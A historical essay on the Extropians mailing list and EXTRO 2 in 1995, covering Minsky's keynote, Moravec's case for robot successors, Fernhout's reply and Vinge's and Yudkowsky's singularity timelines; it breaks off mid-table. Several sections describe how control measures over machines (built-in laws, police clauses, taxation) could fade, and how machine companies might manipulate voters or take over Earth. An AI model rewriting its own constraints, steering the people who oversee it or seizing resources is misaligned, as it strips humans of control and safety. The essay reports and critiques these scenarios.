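# The Extropians mailing list in 1995: EXTRO 2 and the debates over benign superintelligence

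## The mailing list, its missing archive and the EXTRO 2 conference

The Extropians were a loose group of technological optimists, most of them in California, who wanted to use science and technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. They followed a philosophy that Max More, an English philosopher living in Los Angeles, had built around "extropy", a word meant as the opposite of entropy. More led the Extropy Institute, which ran the magazine *Extropy*, a series of conferences and an email list. Members of the list argued about how fast machines might overtake people, whether those machines should inherit the world, and whether they would treat humans well. The Institute held its second conference, EXTRO 2, in Santa Monica in June 1995.

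These arguments share a few terms. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans drive change beyond what humans can predict. Uploading means copying or moving a human mind to a computer. A benign superintelligence is one that does not harm humans, whether because its makers designed it that way, because somebody brought it up well, or because intelligence itself makes a mind ethical.

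Members had already estimated how much computing power uploading would require. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprints an essay from about 1993 in which Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist at Xerox PARC, based an estimate on the brain's energy use. Moving a nerve signal one millimetre takes about 3.2 × 10⁻¹² joules, and the brain runs on roughly 10 watts, so its signals can travel a combined total of at most about 3.1 × 10¹² millimetres a second. Merkle guessed that a signal meets about one synapse per millimetre, so the same number is a rough limit on synapse operations per second. To be safe, he allowed for a much higher 10¹⁶ operations a second, along with 10¹⁸ bits of memory, and expected a machine with that capacity to fit into a cubic centimetre early in the twenty-first century.

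### What the members believed and how they met

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, took a degree at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California, according to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*. He founded *Extropy* with Tom Bell, later a law professor, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, and the first issue appeared in 1988. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* notes that the magazine listed libertarian politics among its topics from the start. Sources differ on when the Institute began. *The Subculture* gives 1990, but the contents lists in Reboil's *Extropy* place the launch announcement in issue 9, which would date it to 1991 or later, since issue 7 came out in 1991.

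*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), a cover story in the British *Observer* of 26 March, portrayed the group three months before EXTRO 2. McClellan spent a Sunday with the Los Angeles members, who had crammed into a Culver City apartment to discuss the Institute's finances. The Institute was barely getting by, and its headquarters was an upstairs room in More's apartment. The members were programmers, researchers, philosophy graduates and libertarians. Some had taken new names, and they had their own handshake. One member, Jay Prime Positive, planned to upload himself and then keep several bodies and several copies of himself.

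The beliefs McClellan recorded were more coherent than the handshake suggests. Members wanted to live indefinitely, and because the technology for that did not yet exist, many had signed up for cronyics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor. Members trusted markets so much that they proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air, so that polluters would have to pay the owners. More said that he would publish only what seemed to him scientifically possible, and that none of the group's ideas needed new physics.

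McClellan never mentions artificial intelligence. The people he interviewed expected to become more than human themselves, through implants, robot bodies and uploading. He does not report them discussing a separate machine mind that might have its own plans. One journalist's visit is weak evidence about a list with hundreds of readers, but it suggests that in early 1995 superintelligent machines were not the first thing members brought up with a stranger.

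McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list, and he called the list the group's real meeting place. IEET agrees that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one.

### What survives of the list

The list began in 1991 or 1992. Readers could use a command to block threads they were tired of, which was unusual for the time. The programmers Ray Cromwell and Harry Shapiro wrote the software more or less from scratch after an earlier version by Perry Metzger, according to a correction in *Re: META* (1993).

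Three people who knew the list left conflicting accounts of its archive. Harvey Newstrom wrote in June 1999 that the list had once been for paying members only, that subscribers could not copy posts to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a theorist of AI risk, was a regular poster by then and mistakenly thought the list had started in 1996. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quoted Newstrom and replied with a long lament, largely in capitals, that compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. Max More (1999), replying the same day in *Re: Nextropians*, told Yudkowsky to relax. More said he had practically everything since the beginning and believed that at least a couple of others did too.

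Hal Finney, a cryptographer and long-time member, wrote in 2006 that the original list had followed a policy of "quasi-secrecy" about its archives, and that much of the discussion was therefore lost and might never be restored. Giulio Prisco collected these remarks in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*.

More is the best witness on whether copies existed in 1999, since he was describing his own files. Finney may have meant that the posts were lost to the public, or the copies may have disappeared in the seven years between the two statements. Either way, nobody has published them, so readers today can't consult them. Releasing them would raise a problem of consent, because subscribers wrote on the understanding that their posts would stay on the list.

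Newstrom's description of the list as "paid-members-only" does not fit McClellan's figures very well either. If 500 people who were not paid-up members were reading the list in March 1995, either the list charged its own subscription or the rule had already loosened.

The end date of the private period is also uncertain. Some later collectors have treated everything before 1998 as private by agreement, yet the public archive that Prisco describes runs from 1996 to 2003. In one of its early posts, *EXTRO-3 conference*, dated 14 August 1996, More (1996) thanks a donor for paying a Swedish member's travel costs. Finney mentioned that the policy eventually changed, which probably explains why posts from 1996 are public.

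A few older messages survive by accident, because somebody also sent them to the Cypherpunks, a neighbouring list about cryptography and privacy whose archive is public:

- May (1992), in *The Cypherpunks List*, introduced the Cypherpunks to the Extropians on 26 November 1992 and then forwarded the message to his own list.
- Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, invited both lists to a party on the eve of the first conference.
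- Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed on an automatic traffic report showing 24 messages from 21 people, about three a day.

Wilson joked that the list had gone quiet since Tim May's departure, so the traffic report probably covers a slow period. Ten months later, McClellan wrote of vast tracts arriving nightly.

Nothing comparable from 1995 has been found. The stray messages are also unrepresentative, since they are announcements and statistics, which nobody minded sharing. The copying rule kept material such as heated exchanges about machine minds from leaving the list. Morrow (1999), in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?*, warned against imagining those exchanges as a golden age. He recalled that the early list had plenty of ill-informed and quarrelsome subscribers, and that the Institute had to set up a governance procedure and expelled at least one person,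 who then apparently came back under several pseudonyms.

A post from 1996 is evidence of what people were arguing in 1996. It may well continue an argument from the year before, but without the earlier posts nobody can tell which parts are old and which are new. The best evidence for 1995 is the printed record of the magazine, whose seventeen issues all survive as scans, and of the conference.

### The programme of EXTRO 2

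EXTRO 2 took place on 17 and 18 June 1995 at the Miramar Sheraton in Santa Monica. The programme below comes from Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*. More gave the opening address.

| Session | Speakers | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Keynote | Marvin Minsky | Why Freud Was the First Good AI Theorist |
| Talk | Michael Rothschild | The 4th Information Revolution |
| Talk | Chris Heward | Human Life Extension in 1995 |
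| Talk | Sharon Presley | Critical Thinking About Authority |
| Talk | Ray Sahelian | Melatonin and Deprenyl |
| Talk | Bart Kosko | It from Fit |
| Talk | Reilly Jones | A History of Extropic Thought |
| Talk | FM-2030 | From Mortal Humans to Immortal Transhumans |
| Talk | Tom Bell | Trade Dress Protection of Virtual Environments |
| Talk | Marcus Krummenacker | Are Patent Laws Justified? |
| Panel | Natasha Vita-More, Fiorella Terenzi, Roy Walford, David Reisner | Recreating Reality, Redefining Art |
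| Panel | Harry S. Hawk, Jeannine Parker, Steve Arbuss, Ray Cromwell, Eric Watt Forste | Extropian Virtual Community & The Future of the Net |
| Panel | David McFadzean, Ken Kittlitz, Duane Hewitt | A World Wide Web Idea Futures Implementation |

Longevity and law take up more of the list of titles than computing does. No title concerns the singularity or the safety of superintelligent machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the best-known advocate of machine successors to humanity, had given the keynote at EXTRO 1 a year earlier but was not on the EXTRO 2 programme. The Institute first put the speed of AI's arrival on a conference programme in 1997, with a panel on whether AI would bring continuity or singularity.

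Titles are weak evidence of what the talks covered, though. Minsky's keynote has a title about Freud but ends on the problem of controlling intelligent machines, and a talk on immortal transhumans could have covered many subjects. The Institute's introduction to EXTRO 2 is in the future tense, so it describes what the organisers planned, and it names only some of the papers.

The panel on the virtual community was about the list itself. Its members included Cromwell, Harry Hawk, who was known as Harry Shapiro at the time of the 1993 software, and Eric Watt Forste, a reviewer for the magazine who also took part in the argument over what superintelligent machines would value. Only the panel's title and the names of its members survive.

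Idea futures are better documented. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed them in issue 8 of *Extropy* as a way to make people back their stated beliefs about science and technology with money. For example, a bank might take one dollar and issue two coupons, one that pays a dollar if a certain claim proves true by a certain date and another that pays a dollar if it does not. People then trade the coupons. If the "true" coupon sells for 30 cents, traders as a group give the claim about a 30% chance, and anyone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 20 cents by buying one.

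By June 1995 McFadzean, Kittlitz and Hewitt had a web version of idea futures to discuss. Hewitt wrote about it in issue 16 of the magazine, and *EXTROPY #17 details* shows that by 1996 he had a column there listing idea futures. They suited a group that kept making predictions, but they work better for some predictions than others, because somebody has to be able to judge the claim when the date arrives. That is possible for a claim that a computer will do X by 2010, but the claim that superintelligence will be benign can't be judged until it is too late to collect on the bet.

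### Minsky's keynote

Marvin Minsky co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. More and Vita-More reprint his talk from a version that appeared online in 2002 and do not name the conference, but it was almost certainly EXTRO 2. In the talk, Minsky calls 1995 a centennial year, refers to Kosko's talk, and complains that he has spent all day resisting Santa Monica beach, which is only a block away. More (1997), in *EXTRO 3*, also names him as the keynote speaker of the previous conference.

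Freud interested Minsky as an engineer of sorts. Most people, he thought, picture the mind as a head with a little person inside who watches the incoming signals and runs things. *The Interpretation of Dreams* was for him the first major work to do without that little person and to treat the mind as several systems with different jobs. (He dated the book to 1895. It appeared in 1899; the work from 1895 is Freud's *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, which Minsky also discussed.)

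Minsky described Freud's model of the mind as a sandwich. The bottom layer consists of instincts and basic needs, along with a way of learning what satisfies them. The middle layer is the machinery for reasoning and planning, about which Freud could say little. The top layer is the superego, which a child builds by absorbing the values of the person it is attached to. It holds rules about what sort of person to be and which methods are allowed. In Minsky's example, a child wants a baby brother's toy, but grabbing it causes a fuss. The most effective plan is to kill the brother so that he cannot take it back, but the superego rules that plan out.

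Minsky spent most of the talk arguing against philosophers and physicists who held that machines could never understand anything. John Searle had argued that if neither a processor nor its database understands Chinese, the two together cannot understand it either. Minsky replied that one might as well deny that cars exist, because they are only wheels and motors. In his view, "understanding" is not a single thing that a system has or lacks. He told a story about a schoolboy who can repeat that the Nile is the longest river in the world but is stuck when the teacher asks which river is the longest. The boy knows the fact in only one form, and Minsky said that someone who understands a thing in only one way does not understand it at all. A person knows a chair as a shape, as a structure that bears weight, as something that fits the length of a leg, as a thing with a price and as a hazard in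 the dark. When one of these representations fails, which Minsky guessed happens every second or two, the person can rely on the others while it recovers.

Minsky thought AI research had gone wrong because nearly everyone had picked one way of representing knowledge and built a machine around it, and each such machine reached a dead end. He objected to neural networks in particular because they store what they learn as numerical coefficients, so the system cannot reason about it. He wanted people to build a "kludge", an inelegant machine that manages many representations at once, and he hoped for real progress in 40 or 50 years.

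Minsky did not apply the Freudian half of the talk to machines, but it has a fairly direct implication for them. In the toy example, the planner is working well when it proposes murder. A better planner would not drop the idea and would probably come up with more like it. The objection comes from another part of the mind, which had to get its rules from somewhere. If minds in general are like this, then whoever builds one has to supply its goals and prohibitions separately from its intelligence, and a machine without the prohibitions would be dangerous however well it reasoned.

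Minsky's account of understanding makes the top layer look hard to build. A machine that held "do not harm people" in only one form would be like the schoolboy, able to repeat the rule but unable to apply it to a case described in unfamiliar terms. It could not reason about a rule it had learned as a set of coefficients. Its builders also could not give the order to a central controller, because Minsky's main point was that no single part is in charge.

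Minsky came to the problem only in the last minute. He said smart robots would work for free, since their makers would have arranged their goals for them. He immediately qualified this by comparing such machines to the self-reproducing nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler had warned about. He asked how to build a system that is clever enough to evolve and think of new things, yet is "never inclined to go into business for itself". A system that can evolve might also revise its own prohibitions, so a superego alone would not be enough. Minsky proposed no answer. He began a joke about how to control the Extropians, broke it off, and offered to start a fight with anyone who wanted one.

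## Hans Moravec's case for robot successors

Minsky asked how to build a clever machine that would never pursue its own interests. Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, expected machines to pursue their own interests and thought humans should be pleased about it. He made the case in *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1986) had advised the press to publish the book. He found only some of its ideas convincing and expected most readers to agree.

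Extropians took an early interest in the book. Reboil records that More, then writing as Max O'Connor, reviewed it in issue 2 of *Extropy*. A collector who had scanned seven other issues listed issue 2 as the only one still missing, in a comment on *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017).

Moravec claims that machines will take over from humans, that this would be a good thing, and that people could join them by moving their minds into computers. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, they could expect machines to take over but hate the prospect, or welcome robot successors but think that uploading would kill the person.

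### Machines as heirs

Moravec began with evolution. For billions of years, living things passed on what they had "learned" almost entirely through genes. Then animals evolved brains that could learn within a lifetime, and humans used language to pass the results on. People now inherit a second body of information, stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. When a person dies, their genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what they worked out in their lifetime is lost.

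Culture still depends on biological humans, but Moravec expected this to change once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job", as he puts it in a passage from organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*.

Moravec welcomes the takeover because of a separate claim about kinship. The argument so far doesn't show that the takeover would be good, since a culture could outgrow its makers and be a disaster for them. The book columnist Easton (1999) summarised the kinship claim in *The Reference Library*: minds are what make people most distinctively human, so the creations of human minds are humanity's children in the more important sense. That seems plausible only if the machines inherit what people care about in their culture. Machines that inherited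 just the engineering would be heirs only in a fairly weak sense.

Moravec also wanted to hurry. In a passage quoted by a list member in 2000, in *Re: Moravec article available*, he reasoned that every lineage eventually changes beyond recognition because short-term demands gradually erode its heritage. He concluded that in the very long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on alone or together with uploaded humans, since the universe will shape both into the same thing. Because change is coming anyway, he argued, people should embrace it and improve their odds of survival. *Superhumanism*, Platt's profile of Moravec in the October 1995 *Wired*, lists the threats Moravec had in mind: ice ages, an unstable sun, incurable diseases, and a large meteor or comet.

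This argument supports building robot successors eventually more than it supports building them quickly. Large comets rarely hit the Earth and the sun changes slowly, so a fifty-year delay would add very little danger from either. Disease is a better reason to hurry. Speed also leaves less time to make the machines safe. Even if both routes have the same result after millions of years, people alive today have to live through the beginning.

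### Whether an uploaded person survives

Many people would not enjoy watching their artificial children have all the adventures. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, offered them a way to join in:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans the top few millimetres of the brain.
2. The surgeon writes a program that simulates this layer, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly.
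3. The patient holds down a button that puts the simulation in control in place of the tissue, and lets go to switch back. There should be no noticeable difference.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue and starts on the next one.

When the skull is finally empty, the surgeon withdraws, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one. *Pattern Identity*, a sceptical essay, describes a variant from 1992 in which tiny machines enter the bloodstream and replace the neurons one at a time. It says guardedly that "what is thought to be the individual" wakes up afterwards.

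The button is meant to reassure the patient, but it can't show whether anything has changed, because any simulation good enough to drive the rest of the brain correctly will also make the patient report that nothing has. Moravec also pointed out that the finished program could run on two machines at once, which would give two people an equal claim to be the patient. He accepted this, and expected minds to trade and merge memories until people remembered mostly other people's experiences. "Life", "death" and "identity" would then lose their present meaning.

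*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec 1992) describes worse prospects, even for someone who comes through the operation intact. Moravec imagined uploaded humans and AI programs earning their computing time in a shared market. The human needs a simulated body to stay sane and has to translate every transaction into something familiar, such as gold coins or treasure chests. Moravec compared this to plodding along in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To save money, the human drops the body simulation, then replaces one mental process after another with versions bought from the AIs. Moravec said the resulting mind would think beautifully but could in no sense be considered human any longer.

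A person might survive the uploading surgery and then gradually disappear by buying one sensible upgrade after another. This is a serious problem for anyone who saw uploading as a way to keep up with the machines, because the upgrades needed to keep up would replace the human. Extropians could read Moravec's essay in their own magazine from March 1993.

### Four generations of robots

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) gave dates for the forecast. Max More included the essay in the proceedings of EXTRO 1 in April 1994. Bantam was due to publish a book on the same theme that year but cancelled it, according to *Moravec's Mind Age* (Easton 1997).

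Moravec put reasoning last on his timetable because seeing and moving had proved harder to program. By 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. When researchers gave them cameras and arms a few years later, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Sight and movement had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand. He therefore proposed building robots in roughly the order in which animals had evolved. He measured their computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

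| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, movement and handling of objects |
| 2 | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 3 | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world and rehearsing in it |
| 4 | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning and language |

The last MIPS figure is probably a misprint. Moravec expected computing power to grow a thousandfold every twenty years, or about thirtyfold a decade. That rate fits the other rows and would give the fourth generation about 30,000,000 MIPS. The printed figure is also well below his estimate for the human brain, 10,000,000 MIPS.

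Suppose a robot is cooking in a kitchen with too little counter space. A first-generation robot gets stuck, and the owner has to move things around or find new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then probably finds a way. A third-generation robot rehearses in a simulation and probably succeeds on its first real attempt. A fourth-generation robot could accept an instruction as broad as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". Once robots make smarter robots, human researchers no longer set the pace of robot development.

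By the time he spoke to Platt, Moravec expected the first universal robots around 2010, the second generation in 2020 and the third in 2030, the late end of each range. He still expected robots to do every job better than people by around 2040. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, judged that his near-term forecasts from 1988 had held up well, with the big exception that there were still no mobile utility robots. This was a problem for his plan, which relied on such robots to pay for everything that came later.

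### Retirement and control

Moravec expected robots to take over human work completely. Shorter hours could not prevent unemployment, because the working day would have to fall to nearly nothing. People could try to live by providing services to one another, but robot factories would not buy haircuts or concert tickets, so money would accumulate in the industries and never return to the people who had spent it. Shareholders would still do well, but Moravec thought everyone else would vote to change the system.

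Moravec proposed that governments tax the robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth, so that everyone would receive a pension. When Blair asked him about this before 1994, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that redistribution was the only answer, despite his own "free-market reflexes", because it was pointless to give people incentives to work harder when even the best of them could not match the machines. To illustrate the result, he pointed to the citizens of Kuwait and to a lazier version of Switzerland.

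The pension lasts only as long as humans can make the companies pay it. Moravec proposed several means of control:

- Only humans vote, and they set the taxes.
- Companies depend on human customers for their income.
- Every company's software includes something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, perhaps extended to the whole of corporate law.
- "Police" clauses make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one, by refusing it services or by force.
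- Antitrust clauses make overgrown companies split up.

The built-in laws resemble the top layer of Minsky's Freudian sandwich. A very powerful planner works out what to do, while much simpler modules determine the machine's goals. Moravec thought a company built this way would not want to cheat, although it might interpret its laws creatively and need a period of tuning.

Moravec also wanted a law for humans that would limit enhancement on Earth to broad human bounds, because he worried that someone who turned into an extensible robot could trample the planet. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal status as a human, including the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to set up a home in space.

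Moravec's programme was an odd one to present to the Extropians, because many of them objected to the taxes and regulation it relied on. It would also have required the member who told McClellan that he planned to upload himself and keep several bodies to leave Earth first.

### The Exes

Moravec used the name "Exes" for the minds that left Earth. Some would be ex-humans and others ex-companies. The ex-companies would come about almost by accident. Taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push research divisions into space, where a small "seed" colony could build itself up from an asteroid. If the parent company on Earth then failed, the division would have no owner, no customers and no taxes to pay.

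Most of the controls would stop working at that point. Voters couldn't tax a company that sold them nothing. The built-in laws would never have applied to ex-humans, and Moravec wrote that in ex-companies these laws would "diminish in significance" as the machines rewrote themselves without direction from voters. The police clauses would remain, and he suggested expanding them into a planetary defence. But he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's tame economy, so the defenders would fall steadily further behind the threats they faced.

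The controls look weak even on Earth. Moravec expected companies to compete by building ever more accurate models of human psychology and nudging their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the taxes and approve the built-in laws. A company that can steer what people buy can probably steer how they vote, and would not need to break any law to do so.

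Moravec expected some decency to survive among the Exes. They would live a very long time and remember billions of others, so cheats would struggle to find partners. They would also keep a "constitution" of basic principles that they rarely changed. But a good reputation matters most among those who have something to trade, and humans on Earth would have very little. He also expected the constitutions to evolve by Darwinian selection, which does not favour principles that protect humans to the Exes' own disadvantage. He wrote that neighbours would probably eat any Ex that fell behind, and that humans who stayed too long on Earth might routinely be eaten too. The controls could give humanity a long and comfortable retirement, but Moravec did not expect them to keep it safe permanently.

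### Why Moravec was not worried

Charles Platt, a science fiction writer who had contributed to *Extropy*, pressed Moravec on whether robot companies would look for loopholes, as human ones do. Moravec cited the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that crafting the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

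Moravec then described how orphaned research divisions might become "superintelligent wildlife", use up the material around them and spread towards Earth. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He put the chance of his overall projection at 50 percent or more.

Platt quoted some furious reactions to *Mind Children*. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose had twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay for the *New York Review of Books*, presumably *Matter Over Mind* (Penrose, 1990). Moravec had several reasons for staying cheerful, some much better than others.

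Moravec said robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. The comparison is weak because children don't usually destroy their parents' home while the parents still live there. He also expected the machines to keep many human priorities because they would grow out of human programming. This seems to conflict with what he wrote about the Exes. If deliberately installed laws fade as the machines redesign themselves, it is hard to see why a general fondness for humans should last any longer.

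Another reason was that the machines could resurrect people. They would be curious about their origins, and would have enough computing power to recreate human civilisation easily, down to the atom. This helps people only if a recreated person is the same person who died. Uploading raises the same problem, but there the gradual surgery at least makes the transfer seem continuous. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec had added that some of the replays might be "artistically enhanced" to suit the mind running them.

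Finally, Moravec said that nobody would be forced to accept robots. People would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious and has their interests at heart. Yet he also told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people" in the way evolution is, and compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Both claims may be true, because each purchase might be voluntary even though no customer gets to choose their combined effect. People who never bought a robot would lose the Earth along with everyone else.

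### Fernhout's objection

Paul Fernhout spent nine months as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. A staff member told him that intelligent robots would make humans obsolete within about fifty years. It frightened Fernhout that the man thought this was good and had the skills to help bring it about. Fernhout wrote a reply around 1992, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, and later posted it online (Fernhout, 2008).

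Fernhout's main example was the hydra, a freshwater animal about five millimetres long. Hydra have no brain, and a brain might make it harder for them to reproduce. Yet they have survived for tens of millions of years, and in the laboratory they quickly evolved ways to cope with high levels of cadmium. Fernhout concluded that intelligence is not the same as adaptiveness, and that a cleverer species does not automatically make others obsolete. Parent species often outlive the species that split off from them. In his worst case, humans live in the gaps of a vast machine civilisation, like cockroaches in a city, and the machines have higher priorities than exterminating them.

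This shows that lower intelligence alone does not doom a species, but it is less reassuring about Moravec's scenario. Fernhout made an exception for a total reworking of the Earth's waters, which would happen if machines turned all the matter they could reach into computers. He also admitted that humans might compete with machines more directly than hydra would. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether space has enough room for the machines to leave the Earth alone. Fernhout thought it did, while Moravec expected competition to make every bit of matter worth taking.

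Fernhout had a stronger argument about whether succession would be good. He argued that "better" has meaning only within a culture, and that hardly any human culture, religion or family would consider its own extinction an improvement. People resist extinction, he said, for the same reason they resist suicide. He accepted the comparison with children but drew the opposite conclusion from it, because loving a child does not make a parent want to live any less.

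Fernhout had another reason to doubt that mind children would turn out well. In 1988 he presented a simulation of self-replicating robots at an AI conference and told the audience that vicious robots had been easy to create, but cooperative ones would be much harder. The Army was helping to pay for the workshop, and after one of its representatives patted him on the back and encouraged him to continue, he stopped working on the code.

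## How fast would a singularity come?

Moravec expected robots to overtake humanity in four generations of about ten years each, which would leave time to debate taxes and pensions. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, thought the decisive part of the change might take days. Both men assumed the same steady improvement in computer hardware, but they disagreed about what would happen once machines could do research themselves.

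### Vinge's dates

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this claim for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

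He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and smarter than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single entity.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Every route except the biological one depends heavily on better hardware, so Vinge based his dates mostly on the hardware trend. He thought linking people to computers would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, since human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

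Vinge argued for a sudden change by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which solves many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such tests faster still and could use them to design smarter machines. In this self-improvement loop, each time a machine made itself or its successor more capable, the next improvement would come sooner. Vinge took the idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had called it an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not to begin in the twentieth century.

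Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts, so machine minds would probably arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. This delay could make the change more abrupt, because the first program that worked would have computing power to spare. He imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

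The analogy makes a large speed-up plausible but doesn't establish how large it would be. When Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two, he could offer only the rise of humankind as a comparison, and that took many thousands of years.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware improvement could level off in the early 2000s because nobody had automated the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would then have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up. He thought this would look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

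### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec's date rests on a short calculation, which Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, set out in February of that year:

1. The retina detects edges and movement. Computer vision programs that do similar work would need about a billion computations a second to match it, roughly what an average supercomputer could manage.
2. The whole brain needs about 10,000 times as much. That makes ten trillion operations a second, the figure Moravec had already given in *The Age of Robots*, and equals 10,000 supercomputers or a million personal computers.
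3. A personal computer therefore had to improve a millionfold. At the rate Moravec assumed for his robots, a thousandfold every twenty years, that takes forty years.

Counting from 1995, this gives 2035. Moravec said only "less than fifty years". An average supercomputer had to improve just 10,000-fold, which at the same rate would take about 27 years, until 2022.

The extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step, since other parts of the brain may work quite differently. But because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error changes the date fairly little. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date moves by less than seven years. Merkle's limit of about three trillion synapse operations a second was also close to Moravec's estimate, which gives it some support, although synapse operations and computer arithmetic are not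 the same thing. Merkle's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ operations would delay the date for a personal computer to 2055.

The hardware estimates could have been off by much more. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might be short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about 67 years at Moravec's rate, and the trend might well end before then.

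The calculation gives a date only for the hardware, not for a mind that could run on it. Moravec thought that AI had imitated some aspects of rational thought, but that these made up only about a millionth of the problem. He was counting on robotics to solve the rest.

### The magazine's forecasts

In 1995, *Extropy* also asked contributors to estimate when people would achieve things such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Reboil lists seven contributors to "Future Forecasts" in issue 15: the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonicist Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, the futurist FM-2030, the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo, and Max More.

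Drexler's forecasts turned out worst. He expected that by 2026 people would have molecular assemblers, which are machines that build things atom by atom, and would be able to revive cryonics patients and upload minds. As of 2026, nobody can do any of this. All three forecasts probably failed for the same reason, since he expected assemblers to make revival and uploading possible.

A year after the forecasts, Hal Finney (1996) pointed out in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that it is very hard to build an assembler without already having one. An assembler would contain millions of atoms, and he asked how much progress researchers had made since spelling out "IBM" with a few of them.

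Gregory Sullivan, another member, was wary of dates in general. In *PREDICTION* (December 1996), he recommended an article by a forecaster named Stine to anyone who liked to give a year for the singularity, hoping they might learn from earlier errors. One picture in the article showed a couple dining in a lunar colony with a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area. Stine had given no year for the colony, which Sullivan called a "good move."

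### Four years to infinity

The surviving posts about the self-improvement loop begin in the autumn of 1996. Yudkowsky had asked why the Powers, a word used on the list for superintelligent beings, would stop at some intermediate level. He argued that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, so "everything goes to infinity".

Robin Hanson replied that this depends on how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. The difficulty might grow so fast that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Hanson thought people knew far too little to rule this out, though he did not claim it would happen.

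Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered on 16 November with a calculation based on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. Suppose that computers as capable as human researchers take over the work of improving computers:

- The first doubling takes two years.
- The researchers now think twice as fast. They again need two years of thinking, but only one year passes on the calendar.
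- The next doublings take six months, three months, and so on.

The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years, approaches four, so computing power would go to infinity four years after the computers doing the research reached human equivalence. Yudkowsky concluded that "recursive Moore's Law" was enough to keep ahead of any task, no matter how its difficulty grew.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion does not follow. He assumed that every doubling takes the same two years of thinking, which Hanson had questioned. To illustrate how much this assumption matters, with an example neither of them gave, suppose each doubling needs *r* times as much thinking as the one before. Since the researchers also think twice as fast each time, each doubling takes *r*/2 times as long as the previous one.

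| *r* | Years taken by successive doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |
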